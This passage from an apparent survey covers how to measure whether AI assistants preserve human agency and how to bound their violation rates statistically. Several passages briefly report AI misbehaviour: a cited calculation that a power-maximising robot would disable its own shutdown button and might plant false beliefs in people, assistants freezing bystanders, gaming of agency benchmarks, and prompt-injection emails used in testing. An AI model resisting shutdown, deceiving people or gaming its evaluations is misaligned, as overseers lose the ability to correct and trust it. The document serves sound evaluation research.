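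In the first example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one version, the assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. The person has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, which gives 8³, or 512, possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. In the other version, the assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. This allows 13 possible histories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore block the goals and leave the switches free. An everyday equivalent might be an app that has hundreds of colour and sound settings but doesn't let users cancel a payment.

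In the second example, a person wants either the rent or the electricity bill paid, and an interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two outputs, a customer who wants the rent paid gets the electricity bill paid, and vice versa. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal just as well, but the customer never gets what they wanted.

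These cases are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, excluding both tricks. In 57.8% of the environments, the same situation had both the highest empowerment and the highest revelation. A developer comparing two designs for an assistant could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the measure, even if neither design is perverse.

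A developer can't read a customer's capability for untried goals from a log, but can estimate a lower bound on revelation from two statistics. One is p, the share of episodes in which the customer gets what they were after. The other is q, the probability that an episode would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. The bound is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If there are ten kinds of request and an average episode satisfies one of them, q is 0.1. The bound is then 2.54 bits if customers succeed 90% of the time, 0.74 bits if they succeed half the time, and 0.15 bits if they never succeed. It stays above zero even then because consistent failure also carries information about the goal. For a guarantee about agency, the success rate p is probably more useful than the bound, though someone still has to label what the customer wanted in each episode.

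### Bystanders

φ protects only the person who gives the confirmation. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team has trouble finding one.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect in simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander were simple programs that walked towards changing goals. The assistants were trained either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander counted as disempowered if its effective empowerment over a run was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

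| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, and the training objective matters most for the more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so freezing the bystander helps. The assistant trained on empowerment calculates the user's options assuming the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

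The choice of reference policy affects these figures. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner blocked by a box, and the trained assistant never moves the box because that wouldn't help the user. An assistant acting at random sometimes frees the bystander, so the trained one counts as disempowering. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing, because it would be stuck either way. The percentages also come from tiny grids and an empowerment measure that covers only three steps, so they are not estimates for real products. They do show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without having any goal that concerns the bystander.

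In a further test with 110 layouts, the assistant trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Training it instead on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward.

Adding people's power together lets a large gain for one person make up for a loss to another. Heitzig and Potham limit such trades by combining people's power with a parameter ξ for aversion to inequality. If ξ is 3, no gain to seven people who have 1 bit of power each can compensate for taking the last bit from an eighth. The axioms do not determine ξ, so someone has to decide how strongly to protect the person with the fewest options.

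### Training an assistant to empower people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. They could not calculate a programmer's empowerment directly, so they used predictability as a proxy. Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that is predictable enough, then stop. They reason that predictable text involves little choice, so an assistant that writes it brings the programmer sooner to a point where their decision matters.

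The method raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally fine-tuned assistant when the programmer was simulated by another language model. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people that compared their assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. People accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other model, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

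The study measured what people liked and accepted, not their empowerment. The link to empowerment is a mathematical argument with several approximations, including replacing effective empowerment with an upper bound and estimating that bound from a single sample. The results are good evidence that programmers prefer an assistant that completes the obvious part and then stops, but weaker evidence that they had more control over the program.

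Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that carry out a user's predictable actions automatically. This would conflict with φ for the assistant with access to a bank account. A customer who pays the rent every month is highly predictable, so an assistant trained this way might stop asking before it pays. Many customers would welcome that, but a predictable choice can still be important. If a tenant decides to withhold the rent during a dispute, the assistant needs to ask that month because its prediction is wrong.

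### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

*HumanAgencyBench* scores what an assistant writes, so it doesn't have to model a person's surroundings. Sturgeon and colleagues created 500 tests for each of six behaviours and gave them to 25 models from five developers. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote candidate tests and rated their quality. Another model, o3, scored each response by starting at ten points and subtracting points according to a list of deductions. In the tests on learning, for example, it deducted seven points for giving away the final answer and four for failing to ask guiding questions.

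| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | Four of the newest models scored 62% to 81%; 12 older ones scored below 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% | xAI was highest, at 50.6% |
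| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62.0%; OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models 89% to 94%; Claude 4 models 12% to 24% |

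The developers rank differently depending on the behaviour, which a single agency score would hide. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and were the most likely to hand important decisions back to the user, but they were the worst at accepting a user's unusual values. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation and the worst at handing decisions back to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that xAI's models did well where supporting agency mostly means following instructions and badly where it means resisting them.

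Deferring important decisions is the behaviour closest to φ. The typical response expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. A chat assistant that does this hasn't carried anything out, so it would not violate φ, even though the user has said they will do whatever the model recommends.

To check whether o3's judgments were reasonable, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate 900 of the responses, with about five ratings for each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. o3's ratings matched the average human rating more closely (α = 0.583) than individual people's ratings matched the average of the other raters (α = 0.320).

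The judge may be wrong, and Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat the human raters' opinions as the truth either. They tended to side with o3 when it disagreed with the raters, and thought that some raters may have lacked time or knowledge. Different judge models agreed more closely with each other, at 0.718 to 0.797. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement was 0.927 on deferring decisions but 0.627 on encouraging learning, so the choice of judge matters much more for some behaviours than for others. Statistical methods can correct a violation rate for a judge's known errors, but they need a set of correct answers, and people disagree about what those are here.

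Each *HumanAgencyBench* test consists of one message and one reply. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer benchmark that uses longer conversations and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. It has 809 criteria and tested each of ten models in six conversations per criterion, for a total of 48,540 conversations. On criteria about agency and purpose, the models showed desirable behaviour in 56.0% of cases and avoided undesirable behaviour in 43.9%. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer but told them to turn it down when they pressed for an answer, which a test that ended after the first reply would have missed.

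Experts who reviewed 18 of the criteria also disagreed with one another, with α ranging from 0.121 to 0.538 across criteria. The pass rate was zero on a criterion about intruding on the user's own planning. The accompanying paper, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), recommends auditing the scoring rules and verdicts before attributing that zero entirely to the models. The same caution applies to any predicate that no system satisfies. MIT Media Lab also notes that the results come from deliberate stress tests, and that passing a test of agency support does not show that users become more autonomous.

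### From a score to a yes-or-no test

A score of 59.5% for deferring decisions averages partial marks, so it isn't a satisfaction probability, which is the chance of passing a test. Suppose two assistants both average five points out of ten, but one scores five on every test while the other scores ten on half of them and zero on the rest. With a pass mark of six, their satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 0.5. Lowering the pass mark to five raises the first assistant's probability to 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

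Defining a predicate about agency requires several more choices. Suppose a developer lists 20 errands that matter to customers, such as disputing a charge or changing a direct debit, and checks how many a person can complete. If each errand is either possible or impossible, the person's power in Heitzig and Potham's formula is log₂ of the number they can complete. One customer could complete 16 before getting the assistant, so their baseline power is 4 bits. The developer decides that agency is preserved if power is no more than 0.25 bits below this baseline.

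| Whose power, and when | Baseline | Errands, compared with baseline | Change in bits | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer with the assistant, after a year | The customer before | 19 and 16 | +0.25 | Yes |
| The customer alone, after a month | The customer before | 16 and 16 | 0 | Yes |
| The customer alone, after a year | The customer before | 12 and 16 | −0.42 | No |
| The customer alone, after a year | Similar customers who never had the assistant | 12 and 13 | −0.12 | Yes |
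| A partner who shares the account, after a year | The partner before | 10 and 16 | −0.68 | No |

All five rows describe the same household and the same assistant. The customer can do more than before while the assistant is available, but less than before without it. Comparing the customer with their earlier self attributes to the assistant everything that happened during the year, including a bank's confusing new app. A comparison group removes that problem, but the developer has to find similar people who don't use the product. Raising the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.5 bits would change the third row to "yes". Calculation can't determine which row "human agency is preserved" refers to.

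A developer could require several of these tests at once. *ComBodied Agents* recommends reporting agency as a set of measures taken within single interactions, over whole episodes and over the long term. It also says good averages should not offset severe failures. Under that rule, an assistant that emptied a savings account would fail even if the customer's list of errands had grown.

The choice of predicate also determines what counts as a trial. For φ, a trial might be a task that takes a few minutes, while for the yearly test it is one customer followed for a year. A threshold of 0.99 on the yearly test means that agency is preserved for at least 99% of customers, and the 299 clean trials needed at 95% confidence would be 299 randomly chosen customers. The yearly test also detects a loss of agency only after it has happened, so software cannot use it as an invariant to check before each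 action.

### Matching words to a fixed list

Once a developer has chosen the predicates, software can automate much of the process of connecting written rules to them. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) translates requirements written in English into temporal logic, using a fixed list of the predicates, objects and places that a system recognises. Given the sentence "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", the program must match "bookbag" to the item listed as a backpack and "shipping" to the loading dock. It first selects the predicate, such as "deliver", and then considers only the objects and places that fit it.

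English and colleagues tested the program on rules for search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. The lists contained four to seven predicates, and *GinSign* matched phrases to them with an F1 score of 100% in all three settings. (F1 penalises both missed and wrong matches.) Choosing among 44 to 175 objects and places was harder, with scores of 91.1% to 97.9%. The complete formula was equivalent to the correct one for 93.4% to 98.3% of the rules. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time, but only 38.8% to 73.6% of its formulas were correct when the meanings of the terms were also checked.

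Even at 95% accuracy, a person still needs to review the translations. If a developer translates 20 rules and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are correct is about 0.36. The scores also fell to between 73.0% and 85.5% for predicates that were missing from the program's training data. However, a person needs to check each translation only once, before the system goes into use.

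For the assistant, the list might contain "pay", "send", "book", "cancel", "display" and "confirm". The rule "never pay anyone until the user has confirmed" should then be easy to translate, but nothing on the list corresponds to "preserve the user's agency". Because *GinSign* is designed to match every such phrase to an entry, it might return a valid formula about confirmations without warning that most of the meaning was lost. *GinSign* takes the list as given, so it doesn't help with the difficult decisions about what belongs on it.

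### Whether agency is too contested to measure

Critics can object that a number gives false precision to a question about values. Someone who wants a chatbot as a companion may feel that a refusal takes away their agency, but *HumanAgencyBench* deducts points when the model agrees to be one. An experienced user may prefer a quick best guess to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge both cases. The low agreement among human raters could mean that people have different ideas of agency, in which case better instructions or more raters would not produce a single correct score.

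Defenders of measurement can reply that a partial proxy is still informative if its authors state what it covers. For example, scores for maintaining social boundaries fell sharply between the Claude 3.5 and Claude 4 models. People who worry about emotional dependence may see the drop as a warning and those who value AI companions may see it as an improvement, but both learn something about how the models changed.

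The objection seems decisive against the claim that "human agency is preserved with probability 0.99", because that claim leaves out every choice in the table of errands. It is much weaker against a claim that specifies the behaviour, the people and the period. The danger is that a developer will test a specific claim like this and then advertise that human agency is preserved.

Proxies for agency are as vulnerable to gaming as proxies for harm, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their scores as targets. Every request in their test of clarifying questions omits crucial information, so an assistant could score well by asking questions about every request, even clear ones. Training on users' approval is no safer, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

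Measures derived from axioms have the same problem. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot pursuing their objective would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. They add that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped people reach more goals. They propose that the robot favour higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

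Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using their log-based bound only to monitor a deployed system, because rewarding a system for how it scores on a measurement corrupts the measurement. A developer could follow this advice by training the assistant to satisfy φ and keeping the yearly test of what customers can do alone out of training. If compliance with φ rose while test results fell, that would be evidence that confirmations no longer reflected customers' agency.

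## Estimating violation rates from a finite number of tests

Once a developer has chosen a predicate such as φ, they usually estimate how often the assistant violates it by running many test episodes and counting the violations. No finite count gives the exact rate, so statisticians use the count to calculate a bound on the rate, which is only as reliable as its assumptions. The simplest bound assumes that the predicate stays fixed, that every episode has the same probability r of containing a violation, and that the episodes are independent.

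### What a clean test supports

An agent gets through n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. After n clean episodes, a developer can rule out every rate that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. Ruling out rates of 1% or more requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

Claiming with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% requires at least 299 episodes with no violations. Claiming that it is below 1 in 100,000 requires at least 299,572. If an episode costs €0.10 to run, the first claim costs about €30 and the second about €30,000, not counting the cost of checking the records for violations.

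When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% upper limit after n clean episodes is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand clean episodes, the limit is about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

When a test finds no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate depends on the number of episodes. After 299 episodes without a violation, the limit is 1%, whether the agent can never violate φ or happened not to during the test. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation.

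### A few violations

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the bound to tests with some violations. Its upper limit is the rate at which so few violations, or fewer, would have a probability of only 5%. For x violations in n episodes, it is the value of r that solves

Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x

The scenario approach to planning uses the same sum. With three violations in 1,000 episodes, the observed rate is 0.3% and the upper limit is 0.77%. A developer who also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. The usual textbook interval, based on a bell curve, runs from −0.04%, which is impossible, to 0.64%, which is too low. Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid both problems because they use the exact probability of each count.

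The table shows how many episodes a developer needs to support "below 1%" at 95% confidence, depending on how many violations the test allows.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.5% rate passes | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

In every row, an agent with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. Good agents are more likely to pass the longer tests. But the developer has to choose a row before testing starts.

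### Why repeated checks spoil the bound

Suppose a developer plans 299 episodes, sees one violation and extends the test to 473. After a second violation, the developer extends it to 628, and after a third, to 773. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true violation rate is 1%, but the agent has a nearly 11% chance of passing at least one of the four, and that chance grows with further checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

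Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the tester check the result after every episode. The tester chooses an unacceptable rate, such as 1%, and a good rate, such as 0.1%, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. A clean episode is slightly more likely at the good rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A violation is one-tenth as likely at the good rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.1. The agent passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20. With these limits, an agent with a 1% rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one with a 0.1% rate has at most a 5% chance of failing.

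In Wald's test, an agent with no violations passes after 332 episodes. Each violation cancels out about 254 clean episodes, and an agent fails if it commits two violations within the first 179. On average, the test takes about 420 episodes for an agent with a 0.1% violation rate and about 250 for one with a 1% rate. A fixed-length test with similar error rates always takes 628. Wald's test only decides between two violation rates, though, and doesn't produce an upper limit on the true one.

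### Bounds that hold whenever testing stops

The score in Wald's test can also support a bound that doesn't depend on a stopping rule. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains the idea as a series of bets. A tester starts with €1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent violates φ in at least 1% of episodes. The tester's money grows by a factor of 1.009 after a clean episode and falls to a tenth after a violation. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because

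0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the rate is higher, the tester loses money on average. No stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so the tester's expected wealth on stopping is at most the starting €1. Statisticians call a process with this property an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches €1/α is at most α. A tester who reaches €20 can therefore reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence, whether they planned to stop there or ran out of budget.

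The tester can choose how much to bet. A tester who bets everything on each episode being clean multiplies their money by 1/0.99 with each clean episode and reaches €20 after 299, the same number as in the zero-violation bound. But the first violation leaves them with nothing. The more cautious bet from Wald's test needs 332 clean episodes but leaves the tester with some money after a violation, so it is better for a tester who expects occasional violations.

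To get an upper limit, the tester can run a separate bet against every possible rate and discard each rate once the bet against it reaches €20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, so a developer can check it after every episode and stop at any time.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a prompt. Sampling stops when the whole interval is above or below the allowed rate. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the choice of interval. With that paper's interval, a developer would need about 32,300 samples without a violation to show a rate below 1%, because the interval is wide enough for outcomes that vary as much as a coin toss, while rare violations vary much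 less. *CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of judgments an evaluation needs by choosing the most informative samples to check, and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

E-processes also don't require episodes to be fully independent. The bet against a 1% rate remains fair or losing as long as each episode, given everything that came before it, has at least a 1% chance of a violation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this property to certify systems of several agents, which often fail together when they run on the same model. Its certificate rejected a true hypothesis at most 4.71% of the time. However, rejection shows only that the risk was below 1% in at least one episode, so an agent that was excellent before an update and poor after it could still pass.

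### Steps and episodes that resemble each other

Suppose a developer runs 299 episodes of 20 steps each, or 5,980 steps, without a violation. Treating each step as a trial would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the violation rate per step, but steps in the same episode are rarely independent. If the assistant misreads an instruction at step 2, every later step may depend on the mistake. Treating each episode as a trial is safer, although episodes can also resemble each other when they share a customer, a bank website or a template for generating test cases.

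Survey statisticians measure the effect of such clusters with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. The correlation is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

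The table applies the rule of three to the effective number of emails in OpenAI's clean test of dots, which had 100 runs of 166 attack emails each.

| Correlation between emails in the same run | Effective number of emails | Upper limit on the success rate per email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| 0.01 | 6,264 | 0.048% |
| 0.1 | 949 | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than doubles the limit, because the clusters are so large. These limits are approximate, since the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. A more serious problem is that the developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the estimate has to come from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded. Without such data, the cautious choice is to count only the 100 runs.

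Resampling has the same limitation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, with all their reviews, instead of single reviews. This accounts for the similarity between reviews of the same paper. If a developer did the same with a test that found no violations, every new sample would also contain none, and the interval would run from 0 to 0. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from non-independent traces as an open problem for agent safety.

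### Test prompts that differ from real use

These bounds apply only to the population the test episodes came from. If 2% of real tasks involve a joint account and none of the test tasks do, even a million tests without a violation can't rule out an overall violation rate of 2%.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as missing topics. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated a 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer. The highest estimate among the question's 25 paraphrases was 0.28. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, older model, and this is one of the more extreme cases, but it shows that a precise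 estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts.

Auditors often look for weaknesses by choosing new cases based on what has already failed. Zhou and colleagues explain that such an audit can't estimate an average rate, because the auditor has deliberately chosen unusual cases. It can instead test the hypothesis that the system performs well enough in every group of inputs above a certain size. An auditor who finds a group where the system performs too poorly can reject this hypothesis, sometimes after as few as 20 observations. If the auditor finds no such group, the result supports the hypothesis only to the extent that this auditor would have found one if it existed.

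### Retuning after a failure

A developer who finds a violation will usually change the assistant and test it again. The new version is a different agent, so earlier trials don't count toward its total. Even with 299 fresh episodes for every version, repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. If a developer tests ten versions that all have a true violation rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes with no violations is about 40%.

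One remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among the versions. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, which raises the requirement to 528 clean episodes per version. The developer has to fix the maximum number of versions in advance, or give each new version a smaller share so that the total never exceeds 5%.

Reusing the old test episodes is worse. If the assistant failed on a message from a particular landlord, the developer might add an instruction that fixes only that case. The next test would then show no violations, even though the assistant's behaviour towards other landlords hadn't changed. Developers can use failed episodes to improve the assistant, but they need new episodes to estimate its violation rate.

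### When the judge makes mistakes

Someone also has to decide whether each episode contains a violation. For thousands of episodes this is usually a judge model, a language model that reads the record. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean episodes that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%. In 100,000 episodes, the expected results are:

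| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and only one flag in twelve marks a real violation. The judge correctly classifies 99% of clean episodes, but there are so many of these that its false alarms far outnumber the real violations. Such a judge also makes the zero-violation test almost unusable, because an agent that never violates φ would have only a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a flag.

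If the developer knows both error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the result. The measured rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.001, which is correct.

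The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of episodes. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 1,000 episodes that people consider clean. The estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The corrected violation rate is 0.68% at the lower end of that interval and −0.84% at the upper end. The data are compatible with the true rate of 0.1%, with no violations at all, or with a rate almost seven times the true one. The corrected rate can be negative whenever the measured rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected estimate, and gives a method for choosing which episodes people should label to narrow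 that interval.

The formula also fails if the judge is hardly better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as in the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models depends on this assumption. For example, a new version of an assistant might violate φ in subtler ways, which would lower the judge's sensitivity even though the judge hasn't changed.

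Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case in which the measured rate cannot be corrected. Their company's agent takes food and drink orders and must get the customer's confirmation before placing one. In one batch of tests, an automated gate passed all 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. By the rule of three, the gate's sensitivity to such defects was at most about 13%. With a measured rate of 0, a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

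The judge model had flagged many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts. But it could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores, and its result depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. For φ, developers therefore have to measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the reported number, because testing the judge model alone would have missed the fault.

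Human review can make the estimate less dependent on the judge's error rates. In the table above, people could check all 1,089 flags and find the 90 real violations, which are 0.09% of all episodes. They could then check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged episodes. If they found no violations, they could be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all unflagged episodes contain one. The total rate for the 100,000 episodes would then be at most about 0.19%. This would take about 4,100 human checks. It also assumes the reviewers are right, which is more plausible for a missing confirmation than for a disputed judgment about agency.

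### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

Collecting 300,000 clean episodes is expensive, and a product with millions of users may need a limit far below 1 in 100,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer tests. A query that gets a safe answer still has some probability of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query and extrapolates from the ten highest values.

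Suppose that the most failure-prone query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of failure, and the most failure-prone in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. The next exponents would be about 2.7 and 1.8, which gives a forecast failure probability of about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore see from a test of 1,000 queries that a much larger deployment would probably include a query with a substantial chance of failure.

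Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for instructions to make dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but they have no confidence level.

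### Bounding the time to a first failure

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal guarantee. Its method predicts how many responses a model can generate for a given prompt before the first unsafe one. For example, if each response independently has a probability of 0.001 of being unsafe, the first 105 will all be safe with probability 0.9. The method produces such a number for each new prompt and aims for it not to exceed the actual number of safe responses before the first unsafe one in 90% of cases.

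Violation rates are hard to estimate because most prompts produce no unsafe response within a practical number of attempts. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, so Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from survival analysis. They train a model to predict how many attempts it takes to get an unsafe response, then check its predictions on prompts not used in training. An algorithm decides in advance how many attempts each prompt gets, and the calculation corrects for prompts that received fewer. If too many predictions are too high, the method lowers them all.

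Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million responses with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and labeled them with a toxicity classifier. The calibrated bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget they tried. The responses to one prompt may depend on each other, which suits an assistant that remembers earlier tasks, but the prompts must be independent draws from a stable population. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a developer can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. A similar method could predict how many tasks the assistant will do for a customer before its first unconfirmed payment.

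### Making rare failures common

Several methods from 2026 estimate the probability of a rare output directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 attempts, the altered model should produce about 50 harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably produce none in 500 attempts.

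The altered model is the target model with a signal added to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reference values came from 10,000 responses per prompt, so they are imprecise for rare failures. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

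Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter the model's weights by training it to produce the rare event, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. They estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, for which ordinary sampling would need about 10¹¹ runs to achieve a standard error of 10%. For a specific rare token with a probability below 10⁻⁷, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. They chose these events because they could calculate the correct answers independently, and most have nothing to do with safety.

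Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. Their program generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy unfinished responses that seem to be heading for the rare event and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each response so that the estimate remains correct on average. For toxic stories with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that chose which responses to copy by their toxicity so far was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because it is hard to predict a story's end from its beginning. Even with the best version, the spread of estimates between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run was unreliable.

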